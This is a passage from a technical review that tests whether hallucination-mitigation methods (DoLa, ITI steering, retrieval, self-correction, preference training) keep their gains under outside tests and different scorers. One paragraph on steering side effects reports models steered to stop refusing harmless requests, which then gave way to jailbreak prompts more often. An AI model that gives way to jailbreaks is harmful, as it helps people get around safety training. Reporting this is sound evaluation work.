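| Llama 2 7B Chat | 11.4 → 11.6 | 63.0 → 61.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on human preferences | 5.8 → 5.9 | 20.8 → 20.1 |
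| Llama 3 8B, trained only on example answers | 53.0 → 55.7 | – |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | – | 57.1 → 55.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | – | 64.9 → 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | 67.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | – | 71.4 → 65.0 |

The 2.7-point gain on one version of Llama 3 is encouraging, and with about 17,000 questions it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Hashimoto and colleagues picked the better of two layer ranges for DoLa, while greedy decoding has no such setting to tune. The other two models' quality scores barely changed. Those scores are very low, probably because chat models write long answers that share few words with a short reference. Small improvements in accuracy would therefore be hard to see.

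DoLa worsened the confidence ranking on all six models tested, most of all on the larger Qwen. It also made all the models more confident, and roughly halved the average uncertainty about each token on the first three models to get a confidence score. If a system uses DoLa and also declines to answer below a confidence threshold, one method may therefore cancel the gains from the other.

### How inference-time intervention works

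ITI acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, noticed that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could recognise true answers far more often than the model wrote them. The gap was about 40 percentage points. They tried to close it as follows:

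1. Feed the model questions from TruthfulQA together with true or false answers, and record the output of every head at the last token. The full set has 5,918 labelled pairs.
2. Train a small classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best head was right on 83.3% of the pairs held back for checking, but many were no better than chance.
3. Keep the most accurate heads, usually 48.
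4. For each of these, subtract the average output for false answers from the average output for true ones. The result is the "truthful" direction.
5. Whenever the model generates a token, push the output of each chosen head in that direction:

new output = old output + α × σ × direction

The direction has length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α, usually 15, sets the strength. Real heads output 128 numbers, but this example uses two. If the average output is (3, 1) for true answers and (0, 5) for false ones, the difference is (3, −4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives a direction of (0.6, −0.8). With σ at 0.1 and α at 15, the method adds 1.5 × (0.6, −0.8), or (0.9, −1.2), so an output of (1.0, 2.0) becomes (1.9, 0.8).

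The steering adjustment is the same for every question, whether or not the model was about to make a mistake. It adds almost no computation when the model runs, because developers can build it into the model's weights in advance.

### ITI's original results

On LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 31.6% to 54.5%, while the share of informative answers fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. Li and colleagues found the steering directions with one half of the benchmark and tested them on the other half, so the test questions were new but came from the same collection and had the same style.

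The paper contains two other results for the same model and benchmark. The share of true answers was 49.1% when the team used only 5% of the questions to find the directions. It was 45.1% in a comparison of different types of direction, although the team again split the questions in half. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap between 45.1% and 54.5%, so anyone trying to reproduce ITI would first have to decide which number to aim for.

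A simpler method also did better. The team put some TruthfulQA questions and true answers into the prompt as examples, again using 5% of the benchmark. They then multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones:

| LLaMA-7B | True × informative | Ranks a true answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| ITI | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 32.5% |
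| Examples and ITI | 51.4% | 32.5% |

When the prompt included examples, ITI raised the score for the model's written answers by only 1.9 points and didn't raise its multiple-choice score. ITI therefore fails one of the conditions set out earlier for a gain to survive, that it beat a simple alternative.

The answers themselves also raise doubts about what improved. Li and colleagues published them all, grouped by category. One category has trick questions about people who share a first name with someone more famous, and ITI changed eight of its answers from false to true. None of the eight new answers names the right person. Asked for a software executive and chess player called Elon (the answer is Gasper), the untreated model replied "Elon Musk." With ITI it described Musk as a South African-born business magnate, which is true but doesn't answer the question. Another new answer was just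 "Jennifer". In two cases the model declined to answer, which is at least an improvement on a wrong name. (A later section covers the faults of TruthfulQA and its automatic judges.)

Li and colleagues found larger gains on Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built from LLaMA-7B. The combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna. Both models come from LLaMA, so these results don't show that ITI works on other model families.

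The directions from TruthfulQA, used without further tuning, also improved accuracy on three other sets of questions. It rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam. The gains transferred, but all three tests were multiple choice, so they don't show that the model writes fewer false statements. Natural Questions and TriviaQA each paired the right answer with one plausible falsehood written by GPT-4. Guessing would therefore score 50%, so the steered model was barely above chance on Natural Questions.

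### ITI and related methods on newer models

The most useful re-test comes from a rival method. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, introduced FASB, which uses similar classifiers to check the text as the model writes it. If an answer seems to be going wrong, FASB goes back ten tokens and steers from there. They compared it with ITI and five other steering methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using cross-validation over two runs. The table leaves out one of the five, ACT, which has only multiple-choice scores:

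| Llama 2 7B Chat | True | Informative | True × informative | Ranks a true answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| ITI | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| CAA | 71.6% | 83.8% | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| ORTHO | 67.9% | 90.1% | 61.2% | 36.2% |
| CAST | 67.7% | 86.2% | 58.3% | 33.9% |
| SADI | 77.7% | 98.5% | 76.6% | 35.9% |
| FASB | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 48.7% |

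ITI again made answers much more truthful, but the share of informative answers fell by 19 points, compared with about three in the original study. SADI, which adapts the steering to each input, reached a combined score similar to ITI's with almost no drop in informativeness. CAA, ORTHO and CAST all lowered the combined score. The comparison is a little unfair to ORTHO and CAST, whose developers designed them mainly for safety, where it is often possible to tell from the question alone whether to intervene.

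Results depend heavily on steering strength. Raising FASB's strength from 60 to 100 increased the share of true answers from 93.9% to 97.8% but cut the share of informative answers from 85.8% to 18.5%.

Cheng and colleagues also confirmed that ITI's directions carry over to other factual questions. Using directions from TruthfulQA, ITI raised the probability-ratio score from 49.5% to 56.5% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 66.5% on TriviaQA. This is good evidence because they had no reason to favor ITI, though the tests were again multiple choice. On six other multiple-choice sets, mostly about common sense and language, ITI raised average accuracy only from 65.1% to 65.8%.

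On Qwen2.5-7B, ITI's gains almost disappeared. The reported differences between the methods imply that it added about 1.1 points to how often the model ranked a true answer first, and 0.2 points to the probability-ratio score. FASB added 24.6 and 20.0 points on the same measures. Qwen's activations therefore seem to contain usable information about truth, and ITI may have done poorly because it steers constantly or because its settings were unsuitable. Cheng and colleagues describe how they tuned FASB but not how they tuned ITI.

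### Side effects of steering

A steered model can pass the test its developers chose and still do worse in nearby situations. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked for such side effects with five steering methods on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They wanted the models to follow a supplied text even when it contradicted what the models had learned, and they checked four things:

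- whether the model gave the answer in the text
- whether it still wrote fluently and did well on general knowledge and maths
- whether it still answered correctly from memory when there was no text
- whether it still answered correctly when the text was irrelevant or misleading

Steering generally passed the first three checks and failed the last. Steered models used relevant text better, but irrelevant text also misled them more easily. That is a serious weakness for systems that rely on retrieval, since search results often include irrelevant pages.

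The same pattern appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. On ordinary harmful requests, the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.97 before steering and between 0.87 and 0.98 after. When the requests came with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, the score fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. None of the 12 earlier steering papers they reviewed ran this kind of check.

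One of those papers introduced AxBench, a large steering benchmark. According to Goyal and Daumé, it tests whether steering can make a model bring up a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even where mentioning it makes no sense. A good AxBench score is therefore weak evidence that a method can make answers more truthful.

### Why gains differ between models

Steering and DoLa can only bring out facts that a model has already learned, so their effect should depend on why the model makes mistakes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated mistakes that a model makes because it doesn't know the answer from mistakes it makes despite knowing it. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions directly. If a model consistently failed a question, they concluded that it didn't know the answer. They then took the questions it consistently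 got right, asked them again with differently worded prompts, and looked for ones that it now got wrong.

Steering reduced errors by up to 22% on questions the model had answered correctly when asked directly, and by less than 8% on questions it could not answer. Even 22% is modest for questions the model could already answer, and a better prompt would have reduced those errors more than steering did.

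The three models also made different mistakes on facts they all knew. A method that corrects many of one model's errors may therefore have few errors of that kind to correct in another. This could explain why ITI did so much better on Llama 2 than on Qwen, but nobody has tested this directly. A test would need to sort both models' errors by cause and then apply ITI to each model with equally careful tuning.

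Simhi and colleagues also found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence even though they can produce the right one. Some mitigation methods do well on average but fail disproportionately on these cases.

### Results by method

| Method | Original setting | Changed setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | LLaMA 7B to 65B on TruthfulQA: true and informative answers up 12 to 17 points | MPT-7B, same test | Up 19 points |
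| DoLa | As above | GPT-2 Medium on FACTOR | Down 11 to 19 points, to below chance |
| DoLa | As above | Llama 2 13B Chat, news summaries | No gain; slightly below greedy decoding on all six scores |
| DoLa | As above | Three Llama 2 and 3 models on TriviaQA | Quality up 0.1 to 2.7 points |
| ITI | LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA: true answers up 23 points, informative ones down 3 | Llama 2 7B Chat, same test | True answers up 28 points, informative ones down 19 |
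| ITI | As above | LLaMA-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, multiple choice | Up 1.5 to 7 points |
| ITI | As above | Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Up about 1 point or less |
| ORTHO and CAST | Mainly safety | Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA | True answers up 1 point; combined score down 5 to 8 |
| Five steering methods | Questions with a relevant text that contradicts the model's memory | Questions with an irrelevant or misleading text | Models became easier to mislead |

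## Do retrieval, self-correction and training keep their gains under outside testing?

Retrieval and training keep a good part of their gains in outside tests, though much less than the boldest claims suggest. The evidence for self-correction is weaker. One likely reason is that retrieval gives a model new information and training changes the model itself, whereas a model rereading its own answer has nothing new to check it against.

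### Legal research tools

Legal publishers have made some of the strongest claims for retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool. Neither company published clear evidence for its claim.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these companies' products on 202 legal questions. They preregistered the questions, recording them in advance so that they could not later drop any that spoiled the result. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They entered the questions by hand and checked the answers themselves.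 They also tested GPT-4 on the same questions, without a legal database to search.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete. The figures marked "about" follow from the others:

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 18% | 17% |
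| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | over 60% | about 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products may differ from GPT-4 in other ways. Westlaw's tool is the closest comparison, since it appears to run on GPT-4.

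Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, its rate was more than 40%, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw.

LexisNexis's links do lead to real documents, so the company could defend its slogan by defining hallucination narrowly. But when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case decided by another judge. A lawyer may find that kind of error harder to spot than an invented case.

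These rates probably overstate the errors in everyday legal work, because the team designed the test to include problems that retrieval handles badly. They also date from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version.

### Web search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions, and another model asks two follow-up questions. In the first three areas, an LLM judge takes individual claims from the answers, looks up the cited sources, and checks whether those sources exist and fully support the claims. For programming, the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist.

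The table shows hallucination rates without and then with web search:

| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Web search greatly reduced hallucinations about research papers and medical guidelines in both model families. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Opus with programming. In those two cases, hallucination rates rose by two or three points, which could be chance.

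Search was best at preventing false references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a wrong or invented reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share of claims that their source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. As with the legal tools, the models sometimes cited a real source but described it incorrectly. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, while the judge could read them.

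The 30% rate for Opus can include true claims, because a claim fails if its source supports only part of it or if the citation gives the wrong year. The questions are also deliberately hard. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly.

The 30% figure is also out of date, because the newest models in the test are from December 2025. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, which came out four months earlier. If that trend has continued, today's models should do better.

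### Self-correction

Self-refinement is the draft-and-revise process described earlier. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes chain-of-verification as a process in which the model writes questions to check the claims in its draft. For example, if the draft says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911, the model writes a question about when she won it, answers 1903, and corrects the date.

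This works only if the model learned the right date but didn't use it in the draft. If it learned 1911 instead, it will probably confirm its mistake. Cherif makes the same point about self-refinement, which can catch obvious errors but is unlikely to supply facts the model hasn't learned.

Jie Huang and colleagues in 2023 and Ryo Kamoi and colleagues in 2024 traced many of the reported gains from self-correction to unfair tests. In some experiments, researchers used the correct answers, called oracle labels, to decide when the model should try again. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right. If it retries only the 30 it got wrong and corrects 10 of them, its score rises to 80. A real user doesn't know which 30 are wrong, so the model would have to review all 100 answers. If it corrects 10 but spoils 10 that were right, its score stays at 70. On yes/no questions, oracle labels could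 produce a perfect score, because a model told that its "Yes" was wrong has only one other answer to give.

Other experiments started with a weak prompt. If the first prompt is a request for a summary and only the second includes an instruction to remove anything that isn't in the article, the improvement may come from the clearer instruction. A fair baseline would include that instruction from the start and use a similar amount of computation, for instance by generating several answers and keeping the most common one.

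Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can correct some mistakes along the way. Fan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning on and off, without web search. Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed, from 75.8% without reasoning to 76.8% with it.

More reasoning didn't always help either. These are the hallucination rates on legal questions at different settings:

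| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | – |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2's answers contained more checkable claims at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, so its improvement did not come from saying less. But reasoning involves more than checking a draft, so these results don't show that self-correction caused the improvement. Without a specific instruction to check, models also repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from a first answer about research papers later in the conversation, depending on the model.

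### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. To reduce hallucination, researchers usually pair an accurate answer with one that contains a false detail. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the probability of each answer before and after training:

margin = β × [log(P_new(better) ÷ P_old(better)) − log(P_new(worse) ÷ P_old(worse))]

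loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its original behavior. At the start, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one raises the margin to 0.139 and lowers the loss to 0.626.

The formula doesn't specify why one answer is better. If the accurate answers also tend to be shorter, the model may learn to write less.

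Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, compared their own method with several others. The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters. The AMBER columns are that benchmark's Hal and Cover scores. MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions about images, Object HalBench applies CHAIR-S to 300 captions, and MMBench tests general ability. Lower is better for hallucination, and higher is better for coverage and MMBench:

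| | AMBER: hallucination | AMBER: coverage | MMHal-Bench: hallucination | Object HalBench: CHAIR-S | MMBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untreated | 34.7% | 51.6% | 61% | 55.0% | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 46.6% | 53.2% | 68% | 51.3% | 51.4 |
| HA-DPO | 35.6% | 52.1% | 65% | 53.3% | 64.5 |
| POVID | 28.6% | 50.1% | 56% | 36.7% | 64.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% | 38% | 14.7% | 62.8 |
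| OPA-DPO | 11.4% | 45.5% | 45% | 14.0% | 65.7 |
| The team's own method | 13.6% | 48.6% | 30% | 12.3% | 65.5 |

RLAIF-V more than halved the AMBER hallucination rate while losing only 1.2 points of coverage. OPA-DPO reduced it further but lost 6.1 points. HA-DPO made almost no difference.

LLaVA-RLHF scored 13 points below untreated LLaVA-1.5 on MMBench and hallucinated more on two of the three tests. The training may not be the cause, because LLaVA-RLHF came out in September 2023, shortly before LLaVA-1.5, and so must have been built on a different model. A fair test would compare it with that model. The other methods changed MMBench scores by no more than about 1.5 points, which is good evidence that preference training need not damage general ability.

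The source of the better answers seems to matter. In a separate test by Yu and colleagues, the model's CHAIR-S was 13.7% when it learned from its own accurate answers and 24.3% when the better answers came from an existing dataset.

### Eleven methods under one protocol

Published scores for these methods often come from different judges and scoring rules, so Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *DreamRealm*, tested eleven rival methods themselves instead of copying the published scores. Two were decoding methods. Of the nine that involved training, they used the developers' released models for three and repeated the published training for the other six.

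The table gives three of their seven scores. HallusionBench asks questions about images, including visual illusions, and higher is better. The other two columns are hallucination rates:

| Starting model | Method | HallusionBench | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VCD | 55.5% | 54.2% | 44.3% |
| | RLAIF-V | 55.5% | 39.6% | 8.3% |
| | SymMPO | 51.0% | 56.3% | 15.7% |
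| | IRIS | 48.5% | 52.1% | 40.3% |
| | C²-DPO | 47.9% | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | CoCI-CAP | 61.5% | 36.5% | 20.7% |
| | IC-VCO | 68.5% | 39.6% | 18.0% |
| Bunny | mDPO | 60.9% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 67.4% | 38.5% | 13.3% |
| | VC-STaR | 67.9% | 44.8% | 12.3% |
| | MED | 61.9% | 31.3% | 9.0% |
| | FINER | 64.4% | 32.3% | 19.3% |

The methods started from four different models, so the table doesn't show which method is best. Only the three built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B have an untreated baseline, and none of them improved all three scores. MED reduced both hallucination rates but scored 5.5 points lower on HallusionBench. FINER gave six fewer hallucinated answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench, but 18 more of its 300 captions named an object that wasn't in the image. VC-STaR, mainly a method for improving visual reasoning, did worse than the baseline on MMHal-Bench and barely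 changed the other two scores.

Cui and colleagues retrained VC-STaR and MED themselves, so mistakes in the retraining could explain some of the weak results. Such mistakes can't explain FINER's weak results, because the team tested the model its developers released.

RLAIF-V's results hold up better. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench is 39.6%, close to the 38% in Yu and colleagues' table, and its rate on Object HalBench is low in both sets of results. But it had the lowest accuracy of the eleven methods on MMVP, which asks about pairs of similar-looking images, answering both questions correctly for 24.7% of pairs. Without a result for unmodified LLaVA-1.5, it's unclear whether the training caused the low score.

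Choosing a newer model may reduce hallucination more than applying a mitigation method to an older one. On HallusionBench and MMHal-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B without any mitigation beat all five methods applied to LLaVA-1.5. On Object HalBench, it beat all but RLAIF-V.

### DreamRealm on other models

DreamRealm, the team's own method, collects wrong answers that a model is likely to give and edits the image to make each one true. For example, if the model calls a small red block large, the method makes the block bigger. Training then teaches the model which answer belongs with which image.

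Cui and colleagues collected the wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B, then used the resulting data to train that model and three others:

| | HallusionBench | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.0% → 78.2% | 47.9% → 27.1% | 30.3% → 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.4% → 71.7% | 38.5% → 30.2% | 13.3% → 11.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.4% → 67.1% | 37.5% → 35.4% | 20.3% → 18.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.5% → 71.2% | 29.2% → 28.1% | 13.3% → 11.0% |

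All the scores improved, but the gains on Gemma and InternVL are small. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the models making different mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B also had the most room to improve on both hallucination tests, so the comparison exaggerates how much the source of the data matters.

The edited images also contributed little to the better captions. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the original images alone lowered its Object HalBench rate from 30.3% to 11.0%, almost as far as the full method. But its HallusionBench accuracy fell to 61.8%, while the full method raised it, so the edits seem to help the model answer questions about images. The results don't include how many real objects the captions named, so the models may also have learned to mention fewer objects.

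### Training methods designed by AI agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to develop training methods for ten problems, including hallucination, which here meant making claims that a supplied source did not support. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. For hallucination, they trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small text model, for up to about 30 minutes per attempt.

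The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks, but not the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement they had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

Llama originally scored 0.577 on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to a source. Raising that to 0.788 would close half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the improvements across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Improving on every benchmark matters because Chen and colleagues found that gains on a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests.

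For all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For hallucination, that benchmark was SummEdits, which tests whether a model can detect inconsistencies between a summary and its source. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model makes fewer unsupported claims in its own writing. RAGTruth does test this, but the agents were trying to improve the RAGTruth score.

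The hallucination method was also one of five that lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points. The team's safeguard rejected a method only if its loss was clearly larger than chance, which with 200 prompts meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but IFEval scores fell for all ten problems, and if chance were the only cause, about half should have risen.

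## Does changing the scorer or the answer key change hallucination results?

Changing the scorer or the answer key often changes hallucination results, sometimes by more than the mitigation method did. In one study, the same method scored one point above the baseline with one LLM judge and 21 points below it with another. When researchers corrected the labels in POPE, the top model fell to tenth place. But some gains survive such changes.

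### Word overlap

Many studies decide whether an answer is right by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, comes from research on summaries:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The shared words are the longest series that appears in both texts in the same order. Researchers often count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

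In an example from Janiak and colleagues' *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies with a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends in "1813". The reference is just "1813", so the answer scores 2 × 1 ÷ (12 + 1), or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any answer of six words or more fails, even if it is right. False answers can also pass, as "23 episodes" does with a score of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

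Janiak and colleagues studied how changing the scorer affects results for hallucination detectors, which estimate whether an answer is wrong but don't change it. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open (real Google searches), SQuAD and TriviaQA. The team labelled the answers first with ROUGE and then with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which could see the reference answer.

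To check the labels, three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed that an answer was wrong in 74% of the cases flagged by the judge, but in only 40% of those flagged by ROUGE. The team deliberately picked answers on which the two scorers disagreed, so these are not normal error rates, but they show that people agreed with the judge much more often than with ROUGE.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, first with ROUGE labels and then with the judge's. Perplexity reflects how improbable the model's own words were. The two entropy methods measure how much ten sampled answers differ, and the next three use the model's internal activations. The last row simply treats longer answers as more suspicious:

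| | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, SQuAD | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, NQ-Open | Mistral, SQuAD | Mistral, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.73 → 0.79 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.84 → 0.63 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.64 | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.84 → 0.73 | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
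| Eigenscore | 0.82 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.78 → 0.65 |
| eRank | 0.83 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 0.93 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| LogDet | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.51 | 0.56 → 0.52 | 0.84 → 0.61 |
| Answer length | 0.83 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.62 | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.63 | 0.86 → 0.62 | 0.93 → 0.67 |

The six detectors scored lower with the judge's labels in 28 of 36 comparisons. The largest fall was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper reports this fall as 45.9%, but that is a percentage of the new, lower score. As a percentage of the original score, the fall is 31%. Since chance is 0.5, the detector lost about three-quarters of its margin above chance. Results were more mixed with Llama, where seven of the 18 scores rose.

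With ROUGE labels, answer length beat all six detectors in five of the six columns. ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, so a detector that flags long answers will tend to agree with it. Eigenscore's correlation with length, for example, was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Length was still useful with the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. It beat a more complex detector in half of the 36 comparisons. Semantic entropy had the highest score in every column with the judge's labels.

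### When the same fault distorts a mitigation result

These results concern detection, so they don't show that any mitigation method failed. But the same fault can create a false gain if a method changes the length of the answers:

1. The untreated model gives the date of *Pride and Prejudice* in a full sentence, and ROUGE counts it as a hallucination.
2. The treatment makes the model's answers shorter, perhaps because its training examples were short.
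3. The model now replies "1813", which passes.
4. The researchers report one hallucination fewer, although the model gave the right date both times.

If a method leaves length and wording alone, the scorer makes similar mistakes before and after treatment, and the comparison is safer.

Janiak and colleagues' appendix contains a real case, although they don't present it as mitigation. They added five example questions with short answers to the prompt. The table shows accuracy without and then with the examples:

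| | ROUGE | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24.2% → 28.1% | 43.2% → 29.2% |
| Llama, SQuAD | 20.2% → 22.0% | 25.0% → 18.3% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 58.8% → 63.7% | 71.1% → 69.4% |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 7.8% → 20.9% | 39.0% → 35.8% |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 5.8% → 16.0% | 25.3% → 22.6% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29.0% → 53.8% | 64.8% → 69.7% |

Accuracy rose in all six cases according to ROUGE, but fell in five according to the judge. A paper that used only ROUGE could have reported that the examples reduced hallucination.

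The judge's figures can also mislead, because they count refusals as wrong. Llama's refusals on NQ-Open rose from 139 to 692, about as much as its correct answers fell, so the number of false answers barely changed.

Replacing ROUGE with another automatic metric would probably not have helped. Janiak and colleagues also tried BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval, and when the prompt contained no examples, all four agreed with the judge's labels less than ROUGE did.

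### Errors in POPE's answer key

POPE takes its answers from the object labels in MSCOCO, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images. Of the questions with the official answer "Yes", 9.3% were about objects that were not in the image, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For instance, the original labels listed a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the "No" questions, only 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous, usually because the original labels omitted a person in the background or a barely visible object.

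Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions, and scored 17 models with both keys. The table shows six of them, with F1 averaged over the three versions of POPE:

| | Share of "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 and rank on POPE | F1 and rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
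| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7th) | 89.8% (16th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

Under the new answer key, the models that answered "Yes" most often fell in the ranking, and the more cautious ones rose. Under the old key, a model lost marks for correctly saying that a scooter was not a motorcycle. The old ranking was also fragile, since only 1.4 points separated first place from twelfth.

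On the random questions, the number of false "Yes" answers nearly doubled for most models with the new key. InternVL2.5-26B's rose from 60 to 111 because the old key had marked many of its hallucinations as correct.

These errors could also inflate the scores of contrastive decoding, which makes models answer "Yes" more often. Some of the added "Yes" answers scored as correct on POPE may refer to objects that aren't in the picture. Rescoring the old answers with the new key would show how many.

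At least one gain held up when the answer key was corrected. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that lets an image model stop early when one view of the image seems to be enough. On the adversarial questions, its lead over a rival called SpecEyes was 1.3 points with the original labels and 1.6 or 1.8 with the corrected ones, depending on the model it used. The system's error count changed much more. Of the 234 early answers that were wrong under POPE's original labels, 137 were right under the corrected labels and 41 were dropped as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors.

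### Passing TruthfulQA without reading the questions

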